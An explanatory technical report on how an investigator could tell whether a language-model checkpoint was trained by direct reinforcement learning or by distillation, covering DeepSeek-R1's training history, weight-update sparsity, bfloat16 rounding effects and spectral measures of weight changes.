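# Telling Direct Reinforcement Learning from Distillation of a Reinforcement-Learned Model in a Checkpoint

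## Two ways to make a reasoning model, and what an investigator can see

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The model's weights are the numbers that determine the probabilities, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Developers first train the model on a huge body of general text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to get the behaviour they want, a stage called post-training. A reasoning model has learned, usually in post-training, to write out a long chain of working, called a trace, before it answers. If the model uses tools, the trace also includes the record of its actions and tool calls.

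There are two main ways to make a reasoning model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek described both in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In direct reinforcement learning (direct RL), the model attempts problems, and training updates its weights based on how the attempts score. In distillation, a student model trains on traces written by a teacher model, which typically gained its own ability through reinforcement learning. Both methods can produce models with similar outputs, including pages of working, some reconsideration, and a boxed answer. An inspector checking that nobody had trained an agent would want to know which method the developer used, but it is not obvious that the weights or outputs still contain enough evidence to tell.

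### The two objectives

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Direct RL maximises the expected score of the model's own responses:

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big], \qquad \nabla J_{\text{RL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

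Here $r$ is the score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes it by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the code against tests. Training moves the weights in the direction of the gradient on the right. That is, it samples a response, scores it, and raises the log-probability of its tokens in proportion to the score.

Distillation maximises the log-likelihood of the teacher's tokens, where $\pi_T$ is the teacher:

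$$J_{\text{distil}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_T(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[ \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big], \qquad \nabla J_{\text{distil}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_T(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given example texts, in this case texts written by another model. Unlike the RL gradient, the SFT gradient uses text that the model being trained did not write, and it includes no reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes the gradients of six post-training methods in one common form with three parts: the source of the text, the source of the reward, and a coefficient that sets how much to raise or lower each token's probability. For SFT, there is no reward and the coefficient is always 1. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) derives much the same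 form for agents, where the three parts are the situations the agent meets, the source of the action labels, and the weight on each label.

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write a group of responses to each question and gives each response a signed coefficient called its "advantage". This is the response's score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of 16 responses are correct and score 1, while the other twelve score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a correct response gets +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) therefore argue in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* that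 direct RL needs a model that already solves the task some of the time, whereas supervised training always pushes the student towards the right answer, however weak the student is.

An identity makes the contrast sharper. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrote the supervised gradient as though the model had sampled its own text. For a reference response $y^*$,

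$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ \frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right].$$

So SFT is an RL gradient whose reward is 1 for reproducing the reference text exactly and 0 for anything else, divided by the probability of the text. A trace that the student would write once in a million attempts gets a weight of a million. Nobody computes SFT this way, and Wu and colleagues offer the identity only as a theoretical tool, but it shows how the methods differ. Direct RL can only learn from text that the model already writes occasionally, whereas distillation pulls hardest towards text that the student would hardly ever write.

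The same thing happens at each token. In distillation, the push on the student's raw score for a target token is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the student already gives that token, so the push is 0.01 for a token at 99% and 0.95 for a token at 5%. In RL, the push on a sampled token is $1 - p$ multiplied by the advantage, but a token at 5% is sampled only one time in twenty. If a signature exists, meaning a measurable property of weights or outputs that differs between training histories, this difference is a plausible source of it.

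Distillation can also involve a score, because developers usually keep only the teacher traces that reach a correct answer. But they use this score to filter the dataset before training begins, so nothing the student does can change it.

### On-policy and off-policy data

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies all post-training by who produced the text. On-policy data are sampled from the current version of the model being trained. Off-policy data come from anywhere else, including human demonstrations, a teacher, or an earlier version of the same model. The paper distinguishes this from the older division between offline and online learning, which concerns whether the dataset is fixed in advance. Direct RL is on-policy, and distillation in the plain sense is off-policy.

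"At that moment" is a slight simplification. When DeepSeek trained its pure RL model, the system generated 8,192 responses at a time, split them into 16 batches, and changed the weights once per batch, so the responses in the last batch came from weights that were fifteen changes out of date.

RL also gives sparser feedback than distillation. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit, however long the response is, while a teacher's trace supplies a target at every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares RL to playing chess without a coach and hearing only who won. It compares distillation to watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves but in positions that a novice seldom reaches. Similarly, if a distilled student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never have made, it must continue from a context that its training texts did not cover, and its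 errors can compound.

Neither property implies the other. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 were all trained with recipes in which a teacher grades the student's own text.

### The DeepSeek-R1 family

R1-Zero is a clear example of direct RL. DeepSeek applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, with no supervised stage beforehand. It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the required tags. The model wrote about 5.3 million scored responses over 10,400 steps, 512 per step. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and words such as "wait", "however" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. It also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which people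 found hard to read.

R1 itself has a more tangled history, and the details matter for anyone who wants to classify it.

1. DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's correct and readable traces, had people and a language model rewrite them in a conversational style, and fine-tuned V3-Base on several thousand of the results.
2. It applied RL to that model.
3. It sampled about 600,000 correct reasoning traces from the RL checkpoint, added about 200,000 samples on writing, factual questions and other general matters, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the lot.
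4. It applied RL again, for 1,700 steps.

The third step starts again from V3-Base, using text generated by the model from the first round of RL but not its weights. The resulting model, which DeepSeek calls Dev3, is therefore largely a distilled model by the definition used here, with a teacher of its own size. It scored 78.1% on AIME 2024, against 74.0% for the RL checkpoint that supplied its reasoning traces. DeepSeek then trained Dev3 with some more RL to produce the finished R1. Cetin and colleagues report that several developers follow this practice of using an RL-trained model only to generate data for retraining the original checkpoint.

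DeepSeek made the distilled models by fine-tuning six open models on the dataset from step 3 for two to three passes. Four came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and two from Meta's Llama series, with 8 and 70 billion. None of them had an RL stage, although DeepSeek expected that one would have helped. The dataset holds 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Its reasoning traces came from the checkpoint after the first round of RL, not from the released R1. The 70-billion-parameter student started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta had already post-trained, while the other five started from models without chat training.

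*DeepSeek-R1* also contains a direct comparison of the two methods on one starting checkpoint, Qwen2.5-32B. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code and science problems. The other trained on the 800,000 samples. The scores are percentages of correct answers, with a majority vote over 64 attempts in the second column:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, majority of 64 | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
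|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero (direct RL) | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distillation) | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scored higher on every benchmark, with the largest gap on the hardest mathematics. DeepSeek concluded that a small model does better when it learns from a strong one, and that going beyond the existing frontier may still take larger base models and more RL. Both models started from the same weights, so the gap must come from post-training, but their training differed in more than the objective. The distilled model learned from the output of a model about twenty times its size, on a broader set of topics, and with an initial learning rate (the size of each step in weight space) of $6 \times 10^{-5}$, compared with $2 \times 10^{-6}$ for the RL model. That thirtyfold difference does little by itself to explain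 the scores, but it would confound a naive comparison of how far the weights moved.

A high score from a small model is at best weak evidence of distillation, because direct RL also works on small models. DeepSeek ran about 10,000 RL updates on Qwen2-Math-7B and reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, while Qwen's instruction-tuned version of that model scored 7.9%. A developer can also add RL to a distilled model. In Qwen team results that Thinking Machines Lab cites, 17,920 GPU hours of RL raised a distilled model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6%.

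### Singular value decomposition

Tests on weights use singular value decomposition. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and the decomposition writes any matrix $M$ as $U \Sigma V^{\top}$. The columns of $V$ are input directions at right angles to each other, the columns of $U$ are the matching output directions, and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which give the stretch along each direction. The list of singular values is called the spectrum, and the number of non-zero values in it is the rank. For example, $M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ sends $(1,1)$ to $(3,3)$ and leaves $(1,-1)$ unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Adding 0.1 to all four entries changes the spectrum to 3.2 and 1 but leaves the directions unchanged. Adding 0.2 to the top-left entry alone turns both directions by about three degrees. Both changes, taken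 as matrices themselves, have rank one. The number of weights that changed and how far the directions turned are therefore separate measurements, and one can be large when the other is small.

### Four histories and three levels of access

The starting checkpoint is the set of weights from which the stage under study began. An investigator needs to distinguish four possible kinds of training between it and the finished checkpoint: direct RL, as from V3-Base to R1-Zero; distillation, as from Qwen2.5-32B to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B; both in sequence, as from V3-Base to R1; and neither, as when a developer fine-tunes on text that people wrote.

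The "neither" category is not clear-cut, because the starting checkpoint may already have learned from other models' text. DeepSeek reports that the web pages in V3-Base's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not include them deliberately. To avoid this problem, it chose Qwen2-Math-7B for the experiment above. That model came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so its training data should contain no traces from reasoning models.

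How well an investigator can tell the four apart depends on what they have access to. It is best to have both the checkpoint and the starting checkpoint. The investigator can then subtract the starting weights from the final ones, matrix by matrix, to get the weight update $\Delta W$, count the weights that changed, compute the update's spectrum, and see whether the main directions of the original matrix have turned. They can also give both models the same prompts and compare activations, the internal numbers that each model computes on the way to its output. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared activations for four of the DeepSeek students. On a scale where 1 means that the activations point the same way, the distilled models scored 0.79 to 0.96 against their starting checkpoints, and RL-trained models from the same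 bases scored 0.9998 or more. The gap is large, but the RL figure comes from a preliminary run that used whatever checkpoints were available and did not match the amount of training.

All of this requires the right starting checkpoint. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B began from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so subtracting the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B instead would mix Qwen's own mathematical training into the update. Subtracting V3-Base from R1 gives the combined effect of fine-tuning and RL. Isolating the last round of RL would require subtracting Dev3 instead.

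An investigator who has only the checkpoint cannot compute $\Delta W$, but can still compute the spectrum of each weight matrix, record activations, and read off the exact probability that the model gives to any text, including text from a suspected teacher. An unusual spectrum may have been there before post-training began, and the investigator has no baseline to check it against. The investigator can search the public base models for a likely parent, and a match makes it possible to compute $\Delta W$ and run the stronger kind of test.

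An investigator who has only the model's outputs, for example through a paid interface, can study their wording, format and length, compare them with the writing of candidate teachers, and ask the same question many times to see how much the answers vary. Much of this evidence is unavailable when the provider hides the model's reasoning. Developers can also easily alter the evidence. For example, R1-Zero tends to write "we" or no pronoun at all in its reasoning, while R1 more often writes "I", because DeepSeek wrote the examples for R1's first fine-tuning stage in the first person, thinking users would like it.

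## How many weights change

The simplest test on a pair of checkpoints is to count the weights that are the same in both. That count, as a share of all the weights, is the update sparsity. For starting weights $\theta^0$, final weights $\theta^1$ and $n$ weights in total,

$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0, \theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\lVert \theta^1 - \theta^0 \rVert_0}{n},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_0$ is the number of entries that are not zero. "Sparse" describes the update here and not the model, which has about as many non-zero weights afterwards as before.

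### Counts on public checkpoints

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) counts how many weights changed in checkpoints that developers had already released. It treats two weights as equal if they differ by at most 0.00001. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same through RL or preference training, compared with 6% to 15% through SFT. R1-Zero kept 86.0% of V3-Base's weights, despite thousands of steps of RL.

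Mukherjee and colleagues use "reinforcement learning" broadly, to include preference training on a fixed dataset, which six of the ten models in their main comparison had. A typical method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes pairs of answers collected in advance and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The model generates no answers during this training, so it is not direct RL. The other four models did learn from their own samples, and training left 68.5%, 77.0%, 80.8% and 86.0% of their weights unchanged. The paper covers only three SFT models, two from the Tulu 3 series and a mathematics model, Eurus-2-7B-SFT, and none is a DeepSeek distillation.

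Nearly every matrix across the model's layers had a similar share of changed weights, except in the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. The updates were also nearly full rank. In four models, the update matrices averaged between 99.2% and 99.8% of the highest rank possible for their size. A sparse update can still have full rank. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix alters 0.1% of its weights but gives an update of rank 1,000. So an investigator should not expect RL to show up as a low-rank update.

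The percentages depend a lot on the tolerance. When Mukherjee and colleagues tightened it to 0.00000001, the model at 96.0% fell to 71.8%, and one trained with the RL algorithm PPO fell from 80.8% to 52.5%. The figure for DeepSeekMath's RL model barely changed, from 68.5% to 68.1%. The percentage can be lower than 68.5% even with the loose tolerance, since their appendix lists a preference-trained Mistral model at 53.2%.

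A fixed tolerance can miss changes in small weights because developers usually release weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose values lie closer together near zero. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring values are less than 0.00001 apart, so a weight can move to a different stored value and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a relative tolerance, counting a weight as unchanged if the two values differ by at most 0.1% of the larger. Neighbouring bfloat16 values always differ by more than 0.39%, so a weight counts as unchanged under this test only if the stored values are identical.

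With this test they measured a newer set of models, including one of DeepSeek's distilled students. The table gives most of their results.

| Starting checkpoint | Finished checkpoint | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT (distillation) | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | RL, mathematics | 53.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Archer-Code-1.5B | RL, code | 52.5% |
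| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B | RL, code | 45.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL | RL, mixed | 38.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL-v2 | RL, mixed | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | RL | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | RL | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-14B-SFT | SFT | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-14B-RL | RL | 68.3% |
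| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UloRL-A3B | RL | 91.7% |

The Qwen3-14B-Base pair is the most useful comparison because both models started from the same weights and reached similar scores in mathematics. RL left 68.3% of the weights unchanged and SFT left 18.8%. In the distilled 1.5B model, the case closest to this report's question, 2.8% of the weights were unchanged, which is near the bottom of the table.

Sparsity after RL also varies widely, from 36.3% to 91.7%. The two lowest figures are for the ProRL models, whose RL ran for more than 3,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and puzzles. Longer training would plausibly change more weights. Mukherjee and colleagues saw more weights change as training went on when they followed a single run of PRIME, an RL method, through 21 intermediate checkpoints, although sparsity levelled off at around 80%.

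The 1.5B rows also show how comparing a model with too early a checkpoint can mislead an investigator. DeepScaleR was distilled first and then trained with RL. About half of its weights are unchanged from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, but almost none could be unchanged from the original Qwen model, because distillation had already changed 97.2% of them and RL would have had to return each one to its exact old value. A dense update therefore does not rule out a later round of RL.

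### Rounding

Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. A bfloat16 number has seven fraction bits, which allow 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. A weight of about 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so the nearest available values are 0.01990, 0.02002 and 0.02014. If training moves the weight from 0.02002 to 0.02007, saving the checkpoint in bfloat16 rounds it back to 0.02002. The net change has to be more than half the gap, or about 0.00006, to show up in the file.

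Training software normally keeps a second copy of the weights in 32-bit numbers, which are fine enough for small moves to add up over many steps. What matters for the saved file is then the total distance between start and finish. (If the software trains purely in bfloat16, a small move vanishes at once and never accumulates.)

The learning rate mainly determines how quickly a weight moves by 0.00006. Nearly all developers use a version of the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's recent average gradient by the gradient's recent typical size, so one step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate whether its gradients are large or small. At the RL rate in DeepSeek's Qwen2.5-32B comparison, $2 \times 10^{-6}$, our weight of 0.02 would need about 31 steps in the same direction before the change survived rounding, or around 900 if each step went up or down at random. At the distillation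 rate, which is thirty times higher, it would need about one step. This difference could make the RL update look sparse and the distillation update look dense even if the two methods were otherwise identical.

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$. At each step, about 99% of the gradients were non-zero, but about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same. This is because a single step can usually change a stored weight only if its magnitude is below about 256 times the learning rate, here 0.00077, and around 95% or more of the weights in each model were larger than that.

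Training probably pushed nearly all of the weights that Mukherjee and colleagues described as untouched throughout the PRIME run, about 70% of the total, but most did not move far enough to register. In a GRPO run on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that only 0.54% of the 32-bit weights were the same after a step, although fewer than 1% of the bfloat16 weights had changed. Zhu and colleagues also report that raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity in RL. They cite Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), who found that the sparsity mostly vanished with 32-bit storage, with no gain in performance.

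The hidden weight changes do not seem to affect the model's abilities much. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run and a PRIME run, freezing every weight that had ended the original run unchanged. The new models matched the originals on 94.0% (DPO) and 90.5% (PRIME) of all weights, and their average test scores were about two points higher.

Sparsity is only comparable between checkpoints in the same number format. An investigator with 32-bit weights would find that nearly all of them changed after either kind of training, and would have to round both checkpoints to bfloat16 before comparing the result with the figures above.

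Rounding cannot be the full explanation, though, because the SFT models in the table also use bfloat16 and their updates are dense. Something must keep the net weight changes smaller in RL, and the learning rate is the obvious candidate. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, RL became unstable at learning rates above about $5 \times 10^{-6}$, while SFT is usually stable at higher rates. If that holds generally, a developer doing RL has limited room to make the update dense by raising the rate.

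### Sparse updates without reinforcement learning

Mukherjee and colleagues offer a different explanation, that RL trains a model on text it already finds likely. They tested this by separating the effect of the text's familiarity from that of the training method.

SFT of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers, which are familiar text to the model, left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, a sparser update than R1-Zero's. A public model trained by repeating this cycle of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning kept 69.4% unchanged. DPO models that had not first had SFT on similar data, so that the answers in the preference pairs were unfamiliar, kept only about 7%, while a DPO model that did have SFT first kept 81.4%. Two common devices for holding a model near its starting point, a penalty for drifting away from the original output probabilities and a cap on the size of the gradient, had little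 effect on sparsity, which was 69.8% with them and 68.8% without.

The filtered-sample result alone shows that sparse changes don't imply RL. The DPO result is weaker evidence against the converse, that RL implies sparse changes, because DPO is not direct RL. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) provides a better counterexample in JustRL, an RLVR model whose checkpoint changes it describes as unusually large and dense.

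It is unclear whether familiarity itself causes the sparse updates. Miahi and Belilovsky point out that Adam mostly cancels out the size of the gradients. The small gradients from tokens the student already expects, noted in the previous section, therefore need not produce small changes in the weights. Adam does not cancel out the consistency of the gradients, so a weight pushed in the same direction at every step moves much further than one whose pushes keep changing sign. Familiar text could still lead to sparse updates through this different mechanism, if its pushes were less consistent, but counting changed weights does not test that.

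Learning rate also confounds the comparison of public checkpoints. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, looked up the learning rates used to train the models that Mukherjee and colleagues had compared. The median was $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for the SFT models, ten times the median of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for the RL and preference-trained ones. They then ran a controlled experiment in which they distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 1-billion-parameter one. The teacher generated the training text in some runs and the student did in others, and in both cases the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities at every token.

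Between 85.3% and 89.6% of the weights stayed within 0.000001 of their starting values at a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$, but only 51.9% to 60.0% did at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. Who wrote the text made little difference, and in every matched comparison the updates from teacher-written text were at least as sparse. The experiment is the best evidence against the familiarity explanation because it changed one factor at a time. It also shows directly that distillation can produce a sparse update.

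The experiment does not show what happens in a full-size training run. Each student trained on 4,800 responses (150 steps of 32), whereas DeepSeek's students went through about 800,000 samples two or three times. The experiment also included no reward, so it compares sources of text, not distillation with RL. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* provides contrary evidence about the source of the text. In one matched comparison, a student that learned from a teacher's grading of its own text left 83.04% of its weights unchanged, against 26.63% for SFT on fixed text.

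The learning rate can't explain everything either. The two Tulu models had SFT at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$, both below the lowest rate that Piskorz and colleagues tried, and their updates were still dense. The length of training is a likely reason, but R1-Zero trained for more than 10,000 steps and its update stayed sparse. One of the preference-trained Mistral models is hard to fit to any simple explanation. It started directly from a base model, learned from a fixed dataset at a rate of $8 \times 10^{-6}$, and kept 76.9% of its weights unchanged.

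Sparsity measures the share of weights that finished so close to their starting values that the saved file shows no change. It depends on the learning rate, the number of steps, how consistently the updates push each weight in one direction, the sizes of the weights and the storage format. The training method matters through the first three. Low sparsity is therefore stronger evidence against direct RL than high sparsity is against distillation. If the starting checkpoint is the right one and only 3% of the weights are unchanged, direct RL alone is unlikely to have produced the model, because ordinary RL runs leave far more weights unchanged. If 85% are unchanged, the investigator can probably rule out a long distillation run like DeepSeek's, but not a short run, one with a low learning rate, or SFT on the model's own filtered answers.

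### The Three-Gate account

Zhu and colleagues think that sparsity is a side effect of RL's tendency to change certain parts of a given model. They explain this tendency with their Three-Gate Theory.

The "KL anchor" gate limits the size of each step. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. On-policy RL makes some of the model's existing answers more likely and others less likely, so a single step should not take the output probabilities far. Zhu and colleagues show that if a small step changes them by a KL divergence of at most $K$, then the change to any weight matrix obeys approximately

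$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}.$$

The left side is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and $\mu$ is a lower bound on how sensitive the output probabilities are to the weights in the directions the step uses. Reducing $K$ to a quarter halves the largest possible change. The argument works without an explicit penalty on drift, because most RL algorithms already clip how much one step can change a token's probability. That fits Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that the penalty had little effect on sparsity.

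The "model geometry" gate determines where the step goes. A pretrained matrix passes on some directions much more strongly than others, and changing those would disrupt the model's behaviour. A step that must keep the outputs nearly the same should therefore mostly avoid them. Zhu and colleagues also check this prediction against the singular values. The "precision" gate is the rounding already described, which hides the smallest changes and makes the remaining ones look sparse.

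The main evidence is that different RL runs change many of the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared, in pairs, the five models trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different data and algorithms. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that both runs changed by the number that at least one run changed. In the matrices of one layer, this ratio averaged between 0.55 and 0.60, compared with the 0.37 to 0.47 expected if the runs had changed weights independently. The changed weights also formed visible stripes along rows and columns.

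They then tried to break the pattern by rotating some of the matrices in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, or reordering their parts, without changing the model's outputs. After RL, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance level in those layers and stayed high in the others. In another experiment, on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they allowed RL to change only half of the weights. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 53.8% when RL changed the half most closely tied to the strong directions, 55.4% when it changed the other half, and 57.4% with no restriction.

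The theory's bound applies to one step, and many small steps can add up to a large change. In one of Zhu and colleagues' runs without a drift penalty, the KL divergence from the starting model kept rising. They also did not measure $\mu$ or the sensitivity of each direction, which would take too much computation for models with long reasoning traces. Instead, they used a stand-in based on the large entries of a simplified copy of each matrix. A supervised step at a low enough learning rate would also have a small $K$, so the anchor distinguishes RL from supervised training only if supervised steps are in fact larger.

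The overlap between runs may also arise because small weights need only a small change to reach a new bfloat16 value, and all runs from the same checkpoint start with the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues found that RL changed small weights more often than chance. This would produce some overlap even if the geometry had no influence. The rotation experiment does not separate the two explanations, because rotating a matrix mixes its entries, which changes which ones are small, and reordering its parts moves the small entries to new positions.

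It is also unclear how much the runs share beyond the positions of the changed weights. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared the updates themselves and found that SFT models moved in common directions but different RL models did not. RL runs could still change the same weights, since two runs may move a weight in opposite directions, but an investigator would have less to match.

A useful control would be SFT from the same checkpoint at a learning rate low enough to give the same sparsity as RL. If SFT changed the same weights, we could infer the starting checkpoint and the size of the update from the pattern, but not the training method. A result from Mukherjee and colleagues gives some support to this possibility. They trained a model with DPO from the same checkpoint as the PRIME model, and 59.1% of the weights that DPO changed had also changed in PRIME, compared with 23.0% expected by chance,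 even though DPO never samples from the model it trains.

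## Which directions change, in weights and in activations

Counting changed weights does not measure the direction of the changes. Two updates can change the same number of weights by similar amounts, but one may only strengthen what a matrix already does while the other sends its inputs to new outputs. The singular value decomposition distinguishes these cases, and in the few direct comparisons so far, its results differ greatly between RL and distillation.

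### The distance between spectra

Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *ISO*, start from the observation that RL hardly changes the singular values of a model's matrices. (The first author also led *The Path Not Taken*, which proposed the Three-Gate account.) Write $\sigma(W)$ for the singular values of $W$, from largest to smallest. The paper measures the distance between the old and new spectra relative to the size of the old matrix:

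$$\delta = \frac{\lVert \sigma(W_1) - \sigma(W_0) \rVert_2}{\lVert W_0 \rVert_F}.$$

The numerator is also the distance from the new matrix to the nearest matrix that has the old spectrum. So $\delta$ is zero if training only rotated the matrix's directions, however far. For the matrix with rows $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, adding 0.1 to every entry changes the spectrum from 3 and 1 to 3.2 and 1, which gives $\delta = 0.2/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.063$.

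*ISO* compares two public 14-billion-parameter models that both started from Qwen2.5-14B, one trained by RLVR and the other by distillation. The RL model's spectral distance was about 0.000006 in every layer and every type of matrix. The distilled model's was about 0.01 in most types of matrix, and about 0.4 in the matrix that carries each attention layer's output back into the rest of the network.

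That is a ratio of well over a thousand, but $\delta$ depends on the size of an update as well as its direction. A large update changes the spectrum more than a small one even if both point in similar directions, and distillation usually makes larger updates because of its higher learning rate. A test of direction therefore has to control for update size.

### Spectrum-changing energy

The product $U_0^{\top} \Delta W V_0$ expresses the update $\Delta W$ in the old matrix's singular directions. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how much of the old input direction $j$ the update sends to the old output direction $i$. A diagonal entry strengthens or weakens an existing connection, and for small updates it equals the change in one singular value. An off-diagonal entry adds a new connection from an input direction to an output direction.

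The energy of an update is the sum of its squared entries. *ISO* computes the share of energy on the diagonal and rescales it:

$$\kappa = \frac{d_{\text{out}}\, d_{\text{in}}}{q} \cdot \frac{\lVert \operatorname{diag}(U_0^{\top} \Delta W V_0) \rVert_2^2}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2}, \qquad q = \min(d_{\text{out}}, d_{\text{in}}).$$

The rescaling is needed because the diagonal is such a small part of a large matrix. A 5,120 × 5,120 matrix has about 26 million entries, of which 5,120 lie on the diagonal, so an update in a random direction puts only about 0.02% of its energy there. Multiplying by the length of the matrix's longer side makes the average $\kappa$ for a random update exactly 1. The maximum $\kappa$ equals that length and occurs when the update changes only the spectrum. In the small example, adding 0.1 to every entry gives $\kappa = 2$, the maximum for a matrix that size, while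 adding 0.2 to the top-left entry alone gives $\kappa = 1$.

The table gives the results for the 14B pair and for an older chain of models, in which RL followed distillation.

| Starting checkpoint | Training | Spectral distance $\delta$ | $\kappa$, average by type of matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | RL | about 0.000006 | 1.4 to 3.2 (mean 1.9) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | about 0.01, up to 0.4 | 117 to 4,810 (mean 873) |
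| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL, over 3,000 steps | about 0.0001 | 1.02 to 1.35 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation (R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B) | 100 to 1,000 times the RL figure above | 89 to 1,364 |

Dividing $\kappa$ by 5,120 turns it back into a share of energy for a square matrix of that width. The mean for RL becomes 0.04% and the mean for distillation 17%. The attention output matrix, which is square in this model and has the highest value, comes to 94%, so distillation did almost nothing to it except change its singular values. (Many of the other matrices are longer on one side, and there the same $\kappa$ means a smaller share.)

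We can also use these figures to split the gap in $\delta$ between the two 14B models roughly into the effects of the update's direction and its size. An update's effect on the spectrum grows with the square root of its diagonal share, and the square root of 873/1.9 is about 21. If we take the averages at face value, direction accounts for a factor of about 21 and size for the remaining factor of about 80.

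Distillation looks like the unusual case here, since RL's $\kappa$ is close to what random noise would give. *ISO* accordingly reports no strong sign that RL avoids changing the spectrum. This somewhat weakens the Three-Gate account, which cites the stable spectrum as evidence that RL avoids a matrix's strong directions. A random update of the same size would have left the spectrum nearly as stable. An inspector can therefore use $\kappa$ to report that the mark of distillation is missing, but not to positively identify RL.

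The changes RL makes to singular values also seem to contribute very little to performance. When Zhu and colleagues restored the RL-trained 1.5B model's original singular values but kept its new directions, the model retained most of its gains. The reverse swap, with new singular values and original directions, produced no comparable gain. They also trained models with the singular values fixed from the start, and these learned at least as well as models trained normally.

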